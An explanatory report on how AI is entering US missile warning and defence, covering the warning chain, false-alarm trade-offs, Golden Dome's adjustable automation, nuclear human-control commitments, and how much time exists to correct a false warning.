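# AI in missile warning and defence: can its errors be corrected, and how are the systems tested?

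## How does a missile warning become a decision?

Missile warning means detecting a missile launch, estimating where the missile will land and telling the people who can act on it. Missile defence means destroying the missile, or the drone, before it arrives. The United States has kept infrared warning satellites in orbit since the 1970s, Russia and China have their own, and France and Germany are developing a European system. Warnings go to people with very different decisions to make, from a president who may have to judge whether a nuclear attack is under way to a soldier at a base in the Gulf deciding whether to run for a bunker.

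Computers have helped to sort the sensor data for decades, but armed forces are now handing parts of the work to AI, which may make different kinds of mistakes from the older software. Whether anyone can correct a mistake depends a good deal on where in the chain it arises and who looks at the result before anyone acts on it.

Much of what the public knows about the American chain from warning to decision comes from SI 534-16, an instruction that US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of US nuclear forces, issued in September 2011. The command released a redacted copy in 2018 to the Nautilus Institute, a security research group. The institute's director, Hayes (2026), cautions that a newer instruction may have replaced it, and quotes it at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* ("NUDET" is short for nuclear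 detonation). Parts are certainly out of date, since the Space Force has taken over the warning satellites from the Air Force. The U.S. Space Force's *Digital Library* also lists separate doctrine on missile warning and tracking. The 2011 text is still a good guide to the logic of the chain, but it describes human crews working with conventional automation. Hayes supposes that AI applications have been added since, but gives no particulars.

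### One launch, followed from the engine

A ballistic missile burns its engines only in the first part of its flight, when the exhaust is hot enough for infrared sensors in space to pick it out against the Earth. When the engines stop, the missile coasts and the warning satellites lose it. The main American satellites belong to the Space-Based Infrared System, with some from the older Defense Support Program. Several stay over the same region from about 36,000 kilometres above the equator, and sensors on elongated orbits cover the far north. Two satellites are much better than one because two lines of sight let the software locate the missile in three dimensions. In 2011, Strategic Command rated its theatre warning coverage of a region "green" only if a pair of satellites could see all of it.

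The data come down to a ground station at Buckley Space Force Base, outside Denver. The BBC, in *'Sparring in space'*, reported from the operations room during a drill in 2025, when one operator shouted "Launch Yemen!" and the rest of the room repeated it back. *First Warning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, draws on interviews with the crews on duty to describe a real attack, on the night of 13 April 2024, when Iran sent roughly 300 missiles and drones towards Israel. Three chimes signalled a possible missile. An operator checked the trajectory and the profile the track was building up, a second experienced operator looked at the same track and agreed or disagreed, and the crew passed the report on. About half a dozen people worked on each track, and because the crew was newly formed, its members said each step aloud.

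A missile heading for North America will rise into the view of large ground radars. Five are of one type, in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and England, and an older one is in North Dakota. The Alaskan and Greenland radars each cover an arc of 240 degrees out to about 3,000 nautical miles, according to Air University's *Space Primer* (2023). A radar sends out radio waves and times the echo, so it measures position and speed directly, and each new measurement narrows the predicted impact area. Because radars and heat sensors rely on different physics, the United States wants both before it treats a strategic warning as confirmed, a practice called dual phenomenology. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive to the units that run these sensors, states that satellite outputs "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning".

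Satellite and radar reports go to the missile warning centres of US Space Command and to the command centre of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian organisation that watches the continent's airspace and the space above it. Staff there compare the reports and draw up an assessment, a command's formal judgement of whether the event is an attack. Under the 2011 instruction, NORAD's commander assesses only attacks on North America. Strategic Command assesses attacks on American spacecraft and takes over from any other command that cannot make its assessment. The warning and the assessment then go to the US president and defence secretary, the Canadian prime minister and a short list of others, who decide how to respond.

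Warning of a missile aimed at a base or city in a theatre, the military word for a region of operations, takes a shorter route. In 2011 the US Army had mobile stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received data directly from satellites. The first unit to detect a launch opened a conference call and immediately reported it to users in the region, giving the country of origin and, where the regional command wanted them, the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center then polled the other units and read out a corrected summary.

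In April 2024 the Combined Space Operations Center was responsible for deciding whom to call. A major there told the magazine that staff first check which sites lie in the risk area, then whether any troops or ships need a separate call, and then the state of the data as a whole. The crews of air defence batteries also receive the same tracks and use them to point their own radars in the right direction, as they did in June 2025 when Iran fired at the US base at al-Udeid in Qatar. For a battery, the final decision is an engagement, which includes both the choice to fire at a target and the firing itself.

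### Three roles, and how each can fail

Strategic Command divides this work into three roles in SI 534-16. One is detection, which means picking out a real event, such as a launch or a nuclear explosion, from known satellites and from noise such as the aurora, sun glare and electronic interference. The sensor or its operator may report something harmless as a launch because it looks like one, or may fail to report a real launch that is faint or happens where coverage is thin.

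After that comes discrimination, in the instruction's sense, which means separating real launches that threaten US interests from real launches that do not, using features such as location and direction of flight. A rocket carrying a weather satellite produces a real heat signature, so the warning can be wrong even when detection works correctly. Strategic Command removes some of this risk by putting pre-planned American and Canadian launches in a separate category. It also lists an error it calls mistyping, such as a crew reporting a regional missile as a strategic one, which matters because the type of missile triggers particular actions higher up. Missile defence engineers use "discrimination" more broadly, to mean sorting real threats from harmless objects, decoys and noise. The broader sense is more useful for AI, since a single program may do all of that sorting together.

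Notification means sending the results, by computer or voice, to the command centres that need them. It can fail even when every sensor and judgement was right. A crew may report one missile twice under two track numbers, so that it looks like two missiles, or send a message by accident. In peacetime, the instruction requires the operator to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a theatre message goes out. This is separate from the colleague's check of the track. In a crisis the site commander may drop the second action, which saves time but removes a guard against accidental messages when they would do more harm than usual.

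Delay is the more common complaint. Lieutenant General Douglas Schiess, whose forces supplied the warnings in April 2024, said afterwards that the system had given allies what they needed but "it wasn't good enough" because of latency (U.S. Space Force, *Space Force and Air Force Leaders Discuss Missile Defense Strategy*). When Iran attacked again that October, the crews were faster. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026) reports that one officer's team cut processing time by more than 38 per cent. However, this is an admiring Space Force profile of the officer and gives no starting time, so the figure supports little more than the claim that processing got faster.

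Russia struck Kyiv with a ballistic missile on the night of 12 October 2026, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Ukraine's partners had given no advance warning. *How do missile early-warning systems work* (UA.News, 2026) discusses possible causes, including bad weather, a technical fault, slow transmission and a political quarrel with Washington, but concludes that public information is not enough to choose between them. Donald Trump denied that the United States had stopped passing data. Detecting a launch helps people take shelter only if they are warned.

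### Why fewer missed launches mean more false alarms

A false alarm is a report of a launch or threat that did not occur, or of a harmless object as a threat. A missed launch is a real launch or threat that the system does not report. U.S. Strategic Command's definitions are a little narrower. *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), its earlier directive on theatre warning, defines a missed event as one that meets the criteria for release but that an operator fails to release. This would seem to exclude a launch too faint for the satellites to register. The command calls a missed event a "mission failure", but has no such label for a false report, which the unit has to cancel.

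Strategic Command states in SI 534-16 that each of the three roles has a rate of anomalous reports, and that this rate "is adjustable" but can "never be eliminated". A toy example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose software scores every hot spot by how much it resembles a missile's exhaust. Harmless events score 0 on average and real launches score 4. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the two curves overlap a little. Over some period there are 10,000 harmless events and 100 launches, and the crew reports everything that scores above a threshold *t*. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*, the system misses a share Φ(*t* − 4) of the launches and raises false alarms on a share 1 − Φ(*t*) of the harmless events.

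| Threshold *t* | Launches missed, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 10,000 harmless events |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 228 |
| 1 | fewer than 1 | 1,587 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches 14 more launches but adds 215 false alarms. No threshold eliminates both missed launches and false alarms, because some harmless events look more like launches than some real launches do. Moving the threshold only trades one error for the other, whereas a better sensor or better software can reduce one without increasing the other. If real launches scored 5 on average, a threshold of 3 would miss only 2 of them, with the same 13 false alarms as before. Any upgrade, including AI, should therefore be judged by how much further it separates the score curves for launches and harmless events.

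In this example, the share of reports that are false also depends heavily on how rare real launches are. With a threshold of 3 and 100 launches, about one report in seven is false. With the same threshold and a single launch, the crew gets 13 false alarms and probably one true report. No state has ever fired a ballistic missile at North America in an attack, so every alarm of such an attack to date has been false.

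The real system's current error rate is not public. Strategic Command blacked out the ten measures it uses to grade theatre warning. Hayes found an estimate that crews at Buckley see between six and 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, but no current figures for how many events they detect and then dismiss.

### Two settings for two kinds of warning

The threshold for reporting a launch should depend on the harm each kind of error would do. Let *F* be the harm of a false alarm, *M* the harm of a missed launch, and *p* the probability that a given event is a real launch. The expected harm is *pM* from staying silent and (1 − *p*)*F* from reporting, so reporting is better whenever *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

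At a base within range of an enemy's shorter-range missiles, a false alarm sends people to the shelters needlessly, while a missed launch may kill them. If the missed launch is 50 times as bad, the formula favours a warning as soon as the probability passes 2 per cent. Theatre commanders reached much the same conclusion without the formula. Because regional missiles arrive so soon, they adopted a strategy that the instruction calls "assured" warning, which puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports. "Assured" here means that the warning is meant to arrive in time, not that it is certain to be true.

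The American warning satellites were built for strategic warning. US Strategic Command's archived *Fact Sheets* date the theatre warning service to the period after the 1991 Gulf War, when regional commanders needed "a single, unambiguous report". The first system of that kind started work in March 1995. By 2011 the commanders had come to accept some ambiguity in return for speed.

In strategic warning, the kind that could prompt a nuclear response, the balance is reversed, because a false alarm could lead a leader to start a nuclear war. If *F* equals *M*, the formula supports reporting an attack only when its probability is above 50 per cent, and if *F* is 50 times *M*, the threshold rises to 98 per cent. Strategic Command accordingly requires strategic warning to be "timely, accurate, continuous, unambiguous" and leaves "little room for error".

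The algebra makes this arrangement look better than it is, though. A missed nuclear attack is also a catastrophe, so a high threshold on one sensor would be a poor solution by itself. The United States has tried to avoid the trade-off by adding a second type of sensor and several layers of people. A false report at Buckley does not lead straight to a launch order, and most of the harm in *F* arises only if everyone further along believes the report. Hayes is still sceptical of the standard. He argues that information in a real crisis is normally degraded, and that a system whose procedures assume unambiguous information is likely to mislead its users.

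The two settings are also less separate than the doctrine suggests. The same satellites and the same control station at Buckley serve both, sending regional data over one network and strategic data over another, so a fault in the shared equipment could affect both. If a missile is classified as the wrong type, a report made under the fast, error-tolerant regional rules could also enter the strategic system, which is supposed to be nearly free of error.

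### Rules, learned models and the person in charge

Most of the software in this history is rule-based automation. A programmer writes down the conditions for an alert, for example that a hot spot stays above a certain brightness for a certain time and moves as a rocket would. In machine learning, engineers instead collect examples of launches and of harmless events, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers match the examples. Because nobody writes the rule, engineers can't simply read it afterwards to find out why the model mistook a reflection for a launch.

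A person is in the loop if the system cannot act until that person approves the action, as when a warning message waits for an operator to release it. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, as when an air defence battery is set to fire automatically. A single switch can move a crew from one role to the other. A crew on the loop has to notice an error before it can do anything about it.

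A machine learning model that classifies hot spots still produces something like a score, and someone still has to choose the threshold at which the alarm sounds. A good model may well separate launches from glare better than hand-written rules do, which would be the move from 4 to 5 in the toy example. Engineers can measure that gain only on the events they have, and there are very few real attacks to learn from.

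## Which parts of this work are being given to AI?

Most public evidence of AI in missile warning and defence concerns purchases, prototypes and plans, and very little describes software that crews use on watch today. The United States publishes more than any other country, so most of the detail is American. Officials and companies also use the term "AI" loosely. A product that its maker calls AI may contain a machine learning model, an older optimisation program or both, and sellers rarely specify which.

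At the start of December 2026, the American public record looked roughly like this:

| Step | In use | On order, in testing or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Processing infrared data | Semi-automated software, with some AI that officials have not described (2025) | Faster analysis software (solicitation, September 2026) |
| Separating closely spaced objects | Existing tools, which the Pentagon says struggle | The same software, plus new sensors (solicitation, February 2026) |
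| Fusing sensors | Conventional software, with staff comparing satellite and radar reports | Golden Dome's command software (first large tests, summer 2026) |
| Summarising threats | AI for intelligence analysis and planning, but no confirmed use in missile warning | Alerts with confidence scores (solicitation, September 2026) |
| Matching interceptors to targets | Rule-based automation in individual weapons | Guam prototype (demonstration, August 2026); a fully automated mode in Golden Dome (proposal) |

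### Infrared data and closely spaced objects

Existing early warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group. Defense One (2025) reported that some parts of missile defence, "such as target warning", already had AI elements, but gave no details. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the sorting of hot spots is now done by a learned model.

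Objects that fly close together are a harder problem. A telescope blurs every point of light into a small disc, which is wider at longer wavelengths and narrower with a bigger mirror. For example, a hypothetical satellite 36,000 kilometres up, with a half-metre mirror observing in the infrared at 2.7 micrometres, would merge two points of light less than about 240 metres apart. The software would have to work out whether one bright object in the image was really two fainter ones. Radars and other sensors face a similar problem later in the flight, when a warhead may travel alongside decoys and pieces of the rocket.

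A programmer can describe the blur in equations and test whether one source or two fits the light better. A machine learning model would instead train on many examples, mostly simulated, of single and paired objects. It may pick up faint patterns that the equations leave out, but it also learns any mistakes in the simulation. The count matters because a defender who sees one missile where there are two may fire too few interceptors.

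Better hardware would help too. On 4 February 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for sensors that could tell decoys from real missiles. It wants to demonstrate them in orbit within two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors*. The request is for sensors rather than AI, although a learned model might well process their data.

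### Fusing sensors and summarising threats

DIU's most detailed public request for AI in this field, with a deadline of 24 September 2026, is for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", software to turn scattered data into a continuously updated picture of missile and space threats. In the solicitation, quoted in Military Times, DIU says existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects" and also struggle to track new threats and keep models of them current. The new software would combine live video, satellite images, radar data, maps and classified intelligence reports.

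Combining data from several sensors into one track or verdict is called sensor fusion, and it has two steps. The software first decides which reports concern the same object, then combines their measurements, giving more weight to the more precise ones. If a satellite places a missile to within 3 kilometres and a radar places it to within 1 kilometre, and their errors are independent, the best combined estimate is good to 1/√(1/3² + 1/1²), or about 0.95 kilometres. The satellite adds very little precision here. It is mainly useful as independent confirmation of what the radar has detected, and that benefit disappears if the software has matched the radar track to the wrong hot spot. With hundreds of objects in the air, matching is the harder step, and the one where a learned model would help more.

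DIU wants results on the screen within five seconds of the data's arrival, and preferably within two. The software should normally handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to 5 gigabytes. At 30 megabytes a minute, clearing a 5-gigabyte burst would take nearly three hours, and bursts are likely during a large attack. The accuracy requirement that Military Times reports is much looser. Contractors should show "significant" improvements over existing systems in detecting, characterising and attributing events. A contractor can't tell from that how many false alarms would be acceptable.

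The output would be "confidence-scored alerts". A score of 90 per cent is useful for setting a threshold only if about nine in ten alerts with that score are real. Engineers call scores that meet this condition calibrated, but calibration is hard to check because real attacks are rare.

DIU also wants the alerts to work with an analyst in the loop, with a person on the loop, or with full automation. The software would therefore produce both displays for people and a fast data feed for other machines. With no change to the model, an alert could wait for an analyst in one setting and trigger another program in a different one.

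Other officials describe AI's job as preparing choices for people. A Pentagon official quoted in Breaking Defense's *To overcome Golden Dome affordability hurdle, DoD needs acquisition reform* (2026) expected it to sift large amounts of data and "rapidly present options to decision-makers". The Pentagon has already used AI for similar work outside missile warning, in intelligence analysis and planning for recent operations in Iran, according to Scharre and Depp's *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026). Analysts planning an operation usually have longer to check a summary than a warning crew would.

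### Matching interceptors to targets

Suppose a defender has 12 interceptors for ten incoming missiles, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. If the defender fires one at each missile, an average of two missiles will get through. Firing the two spares at two different missiles cuts the average to 1.68, and the spares should go to the missiles that would do the most damage. If the interceptors differ in range, speed and price, there are a trillion ways to assign them to the missiles. Computers have handled problems like this for decades without machine learning. A newer program may find a good answer faster, but if the previous step has labelled a piece of debris as a warhead, even the best plan will use an interceptor on it.

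Lockheed Martin (2026) demonstrated a program for this task in August, at an army laboratory in Texas, as a candidate for the defence of Guam, the American island in the western Pacific. The Army had asked for proposals in June. The prototype merged data from several air defence systems, followed hundreds of tracks in a simulated attack and recommended a response to each threat. Lockheed describes the method as "algorithmic shot selection informed by thousands of simulations", which could mean either machine learning or conventional optimisation. It also calls the system "fielded in one week", though it was set up in the laboratory. The press release doesn't state how often the recommendations were right. Lockheed fairly points out that operators without such a system have to juggle documents, phone calls and hand calculations, and make errors too.

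The Army's plans go further than recommendations. *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (Defense News, March 2025) reported that the service would use its work on Guam to add AI and autonomy to later defences, starting with a list of the functions that people perform at each operator's terminal. Defense One reported that Pentagon slides shown to industry at a conference that August included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", but officials did not explain what it meant in practice. Dan Wald, an AI director at the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, interpreted it at the conference as moving people from being in the loop to being on the loop.

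The last step, telling people to take cover, can be automated without AI. In Israel, a radar detection can trigger a public warning within seconds without human involvement, because officials wrote the rules in advance and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) recommends that approach as a model for the United States. However, sheltering in response to a false alarm costs less than firing an interceptor.

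### Golden Dome and its adjustable automation

Golden Dome is the US programme for a layered missile defence of the homeland, which President Trump ordered in January 2025. The existing defence was designed for a limited attack from a country such as North Korea or Iran, while Golden Dome is also meant to counter Russia and China. In April, its director, General Michael Guetlein, told a Senate subcommittee that it was a "system of systems" that would connect existing sensors and interceptors and add new ones, and put the cost at about $185 billion through 2035 (*Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America*, 2026). The Congressional Budget Office estimated more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein replied that this figure did not reflect what his office was building.

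Outsiders have trouble settling that argument because the design is secret. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*, from January 2026, Guetlein defended the secrecy as necessary to protect the system from adversaries. He has since said that a first stage, due in 2028, would protect against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a strike meant to destroy the country's leadership, and that the full system would follow by 2035. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* suggests that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska with some changes, Patriot and THAAD batteries, and extra protection for Washington and Strategic Command, though this is the publication's inference and not an official description.

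Guetlein's first priority for 2026 was command and control, the software that links sensors, weapons and commanders. He called it a "glue layer" on top of the command systems that each weapon already has, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027* (2026). A coalition of companies is building the software, and the first large tests focused on it, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

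Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026) gives the fullest direct report of what Guetlein wants AI to do in this layer, from a symposium in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 August 2026. He said that the programme used AI "primarily" to combine data from military, commercial, civil and some allied sensors. The system must then make sense of the data, pick the best weapon for each threat, intercept it and judge whether the interception worked, all of which, he said, "requires a bunch of artificial intelligence". Operators would be able to choose how much to automate, "from none to fully automated".

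A month later, on 14 September, Guetlein said that choice depended on the level of threat. In peacetime, control could be "100% human-in-the-loop", and as a threat accelerated, "we can move more and more toward more and more automation". Gopalaswamy and Dant quote these remarks in an opinion article, and they match what he told Defense Daily in August. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) also reported that month that senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in the command system.

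Others want more automation from the start. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that the command system must make decisions without human input (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Major General Mark Piper of NORAD has called for an automated network that responds in milliseconds (La Nación, *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*).

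The number of decisions seems a better argument for automation than the need to make each one in milliseconds. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves time for a person to approve one shot, at least against a missile that has finished its burn. But if one operator needed ten seconds per approval, 300 shots would take 50 minutes. Interceptors in orbit would leave much less time, because they are partly meant to hit missiles while the engines are still burning, which lasts only a few minutes. Even then, people could approve the shots if several officers shared the work or one approved a plan for a whole raid.

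Gopalaswamy and Dant support Golden Dome and accept that people can't approve each shot in a large attack, but they object that Guetlein has described a slider without saying who moves it. They ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system may then take on by itself, and what happens if an adversary learns what moves the setting. Much of the evidence of acceleration would come from the same sensors and software that feed the weapons, so a large enough false alarm could lead commanders to take people out of the loop when they were most needed.

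They also searched the contracts announced so far and found none for the rule that connects sensor to weapon, or for a test to show that the rule works. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the programme is secret and its command software is clearly in development. But they are still right that no published rule assigns control of the setting.

### What Strategic Command says about AI

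US Strategic Command wants AI to give commanders information faster, but not to decide on nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said in October 2024 that AI would improve decision-making but must never make those decisions for people. At the command's 2026 symposium, his successor, Admiral Richard Correll, listed integrating AI among the current modernisation efforts, according to Defense Daily's *STRATCOM*.

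The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the last full statement of US nuclear policy, is more specific. It promises to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" appears to cover strategic warning. On a plain reading, a model could sort the data, but a person would have to review its output before any critical report went out. How much warning work this covers depends on which tasks count as critical.

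It is unclear how firmly the promise still stands. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Saalman (2026) notes that the Trump administration published no nuclear posture review in 2025 and that its AI plan of that year put competitiveness ahead of regulation. Saalman adds that American officials speak of "human control" over nuclear decisions but only of "human judgement" over the use of conventional weapons. Golden Dome's interceptors would be conventional, so the nuclear promise probably does not cover a decision to fire one, even though the same warning data could inform both decisions.

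Analysts disagree about how far AI has entered the nuclear side of this work. Scharre and Depp judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and office work, though they cite cybersecurity for nuclear communications as an area of continuing progress. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* argues from contracts, government documents and commanders' remarks that AI is entering the systems that predict launches before they happen. Contract records are good evidence that the Pentagon is paying for such tools, but they show little about what crews use. Neither account shows that a learned model now helps confirm a strategic warning.

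### China and Russia

China's official papers state principles but give few details. A November 2025 white paper includes strategic early warning among the capabilities of the nuclear force that China is building. Saalman, relying mostly on technical journals, news and industry reports, lists radars and early warning platforms among the systems where China has integrated AI for decision-making and situational awareness. China is also thought to be building a layered network of warning satellites and long-range radars. AI would presumably help its forces sift the resulting data, but this is Saalman's inference, and Beijing has not announced it.

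Chinese researchers have publicly argued for such uses. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when nuclear states distrust each other. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote that AI could make early warning more reliable and so reduce misjudgement. Other Chinese experts worry that AI could speed up escalation or weaken deterrence, and some see risks in sensor fusion itself. These scholars' arguments are not evidence of what the armed forces have installed.

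In November 2024 China and the United States jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, so it leaves both countries free to use AI in the warning that comes before it. China's 2025 white paper on arms control went back to a vaguer phrase, human control over "relevant weapon systems". Saalman finds China's definition of human control unclear.

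Saalman's survey does not cover Russia, for which there is even less public evidence. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, two former US officials, Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, discuss why Russia might need an automated nuclear chain of command when the United States does not. Vaddi cites the Soviet system Perimeter, or Dead Hand, as a precedent. It was designed to get launch orders to surviving missiles if an attack cut off the leadership. Perimeter dates from the 1980s and used conventional automation, so it is poor evidence of what Russia now does with machine learning in its warning satellites and radars.

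## When can an error still be undone?

People may be able to correct a mistake in a warning or defence system in three ways. A warning centre can withdraw a wrong report, for instance by telling everyone it called that the "missile" was a satellite launcher. A commander can stop a wrong action, for example by recalling a bomber already on its way. Engineers can repair the system so that it doesn't make the same mistake again.

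Withdrawing a report is easy as long as nobody has acted on it. Stopping an action is harder because the correction has to reach the people carrying it out, and some actions can't be stopped. Commanders can recall bombers but can't disable an intercontinental missile after launch, according to Peter Hays's *On the Precipice* (2026), a study of nuclear command systems for the Federation of American Scientists. (Hays is not the Hayes who analysed Strategic Command's instruction.) A wrong action can also begin without a wrong warning. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), the former missile launch officer Bruce Blair mentions an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He doesn't explain how anyone caught the error.

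A crew that withdraws a false report in time has not fixed the fault that produced it. Engineers don't have to repair the fault within minutes, but they do have to finish before the same conditions recur, and first they need to learn that an error happened and work out why. If the software follows written rules, they can often change the rule that failed. If it is a learned model, they usually have to add examples and retrain it, which can change its answers on events it used to get right.

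### The time condition

Withdrawing a report or stopping an action works only if

*N* + *P* + *R* < *T*

*N* is the time it takes someone to notice the mistake, *P* is the time to pass the correction to whoever is acting on the mistake, and *R* is the time to reverse the action. *T* is the time until the first step that nobody can reverse. *N* and *T* start when the mistake is made, *P* starts when someone notices it, and *R* starts when the correction arrives.

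After a missed launch, the enemy's warhead sets *T*, but after a false alarm *T* depends on when the defender first does something irreversible, such as firing its own missiles. A government can therefore lengthen *T* for false alarms by deciding to wait, though it won't know at the time that waiting is safe. If the response to a warning is only to take shelter, the condition hardly matters, because people can leave the shelters after a false alarm.

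### Half an hour from Russia

An intercontinental missile takes 30 to 35 minutes to fly 9,000 to 10,000 kilometres, according to *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026). The timings below come from Blair's detailed public account of how American officials would use those minutes, which is also the basis for Wright and Fetter's own table. The National Security Archive (2019) judged Blair the most persistent critic of launch on warning, the option of firing missiles before the enemy's warheads land. His timings describe people following a procedure with conventional computers, and he mentions no AI.

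| Minutes after the apparent launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the exhaust |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat |
| 4–10 | The president joins a conference and hears the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles, if there are any |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The order goes out and crews authenticate it |
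| 22–27 | Missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Enemy warheads begin to explode, if there are any |
| 35–40 | Submarines begin to fire |
| 8–12 hours | Bombers begin to attack |

Suppose the alarm is false and the radars detect nothing. Staff conclude at minute 15 that no missile is coming, so *N* is 15, and they take another minute to tell the president. No order has gone out, so *R* is zero. The correction arrives at minute 16, a minute before the president is due to decide.

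An error is much harder to undo if the doubts come after the launch order. The first missile leaves five minutes after the president's decision. If a cancellation took the same route at the same speed, *R* would also be five minutes, and the president would have to cancel by minute 17, which is when the order goes out. A cancellation at minute 20 would reach the crews at minute 25 and hold back only the later part of the salvo. Blair doesn't describe a faster route for a stop order, although one may exist.

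In practice, therefore, a launch of the silo missiles cannot be undone once the order is given. Submarines and bombers would fire after minute 30, by which time a false alarm would be clear because no warheads had landed. Only the silo missiles would leave before then, by about five to eight minutes.

One rule makes this error less likely than the short time available would suggest. According to Wright and Fetter, current doctrine allows the United States to launch its silo missiles on warning only if both satellites and radars have detected the attack. A fault in the satellites alone should therefore not lead to a launch. To cause a mistaken launch, an error would have to affect both kinds of sensor or enter the chain after staff had combined the satellite and radar reports.

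Estimates of how long the president would have to decide vary. Blair's timeline allows about seven minutes, and the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who put it below ten. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis gives a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, but that includes the warning crews' work, and he allows only two minutes for launching silo missiles. Those two minutes probably cover only the launch crews' final steps, which would fit Blair's timings.

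### Twelve minutes from a submarine

Blair (2007) puts the flight times of incoming missiles at 12 to 30 minutes. Twelve minutes fits a missile launched from a submarine near the coast, which is a bad case rather than the usual one. In a test in March 2005, an American Trident missile reportedly covered 2,200 kilometres on a lowered path in 11 to 12 minutes. Wright and Fetter, who cite the test, know of no Russian or Chinese test of a long-range missile on such a path, and note that a submarine so close would be at risk from American anti-submarine forces.

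Blair's procedure doesn't fit into 12 minutes. The warning teams report at minute 4 and the launch sequence takes five minutes, so the president would have to decide by minute 7 to launch silo missiles before minute 12. That leaves three minutes to reach the president, explain the threat and choose a response, compared with 13 in an intercontinental attack.

If officials kept to their usual pace, a false alarm of this kind would probably be harmless, because minute 12 would pass without an impact, five minutes before the president was due to decide. Short flight times make false alarms more dangerous mainly because they lead governments to cut steps from the procedure or delegate authority in advance.

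Wright and Fetter describe a weapon that would add to that temptation. It enters a low orbit, then brakes to drop onto its target before completing a full circuit. They estimate that radars would detect it at minute 15 and its warheads would explode at minute 20. With a five-minute launch sequence, a president who waited for radar confirmation would have no time left to think.

Other kinds of warning leave even less time. The times here are rough, and the time for regional missiles is an estimate from simple ballistics for ranges of 300 to 1,000 kilometres.

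| Case | Time available | First irreversible step after a false alarm | Best chance to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional missile | About 5 to 9 minutes | None if people only shelter, otherwise firing an interceptor | A second sensor, or a corrected call to the region |
| Air-defence shot | Seconds | A hit on a friendly or civilian aircraft | Before firing, since few shots leave time afterwards |
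| Drone swarm | Minutes for the group, seconds for each drone | Each shot fired at the wrong object | Rules that the crew sets before the drones arrive |

### Why false alarms need a doubter

If a warning system misses a launch, the error becomes clear when the missile hits. That is too late for the people at the target, but a president whose forces survive can still respond. A false alarm would also become clear if everyone waited long enough and no missile arrived. But launch on warning means firing before the expected impact, so a false alarm can be caught in time only if someone doubts it and has something to check it against.

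*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), an essay in War on the Rocks, uses a fictional sergeant to illustrate how hard that may be for the first person to see the alarm. He has less than two minutes to evaluate and report a warning. He used to check alerts against the raw sensor data, but the new machine-learning software doesn't show it to him. In the terms used above, the software has shortened the analysis and lengthened *N*. No public evidence shows that real crews have lost access to their raw data, so the scenario is a caution about design.

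Doubt can also cause errors when a launch appears harmless. An attacker could disguise an orbital weapon as a satellite launch. Warning crews would detect the rocket, recognise the launch site and booster, and classify it as harmless. In Wright and Fetter's example of a Russian launch, they would have 21 minutes to reconsider, but no reason to do so until the weapon fired its braking rocket, less than nine minutes before impact. Russia and China together launched 110 space rockets in 2025. The false alarms from treating each one as a possible attack would far outnumber the missed attacks this prevented.

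Staff correctly identified every past false warning before it reached a presidential decision, according to *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered and the Institute for Defense Analyses carried out. The institute considers a massive launch against no threat at all extremely unlikely. It worries more that in a real war, leaders short of time will misread a real attack or fail to act when they should. A clean record over a few decades is good evidence that false warnings rarely get as far as a presidential decision, but it is weaker evidence about a new sensor network or a new model, which has no such record.

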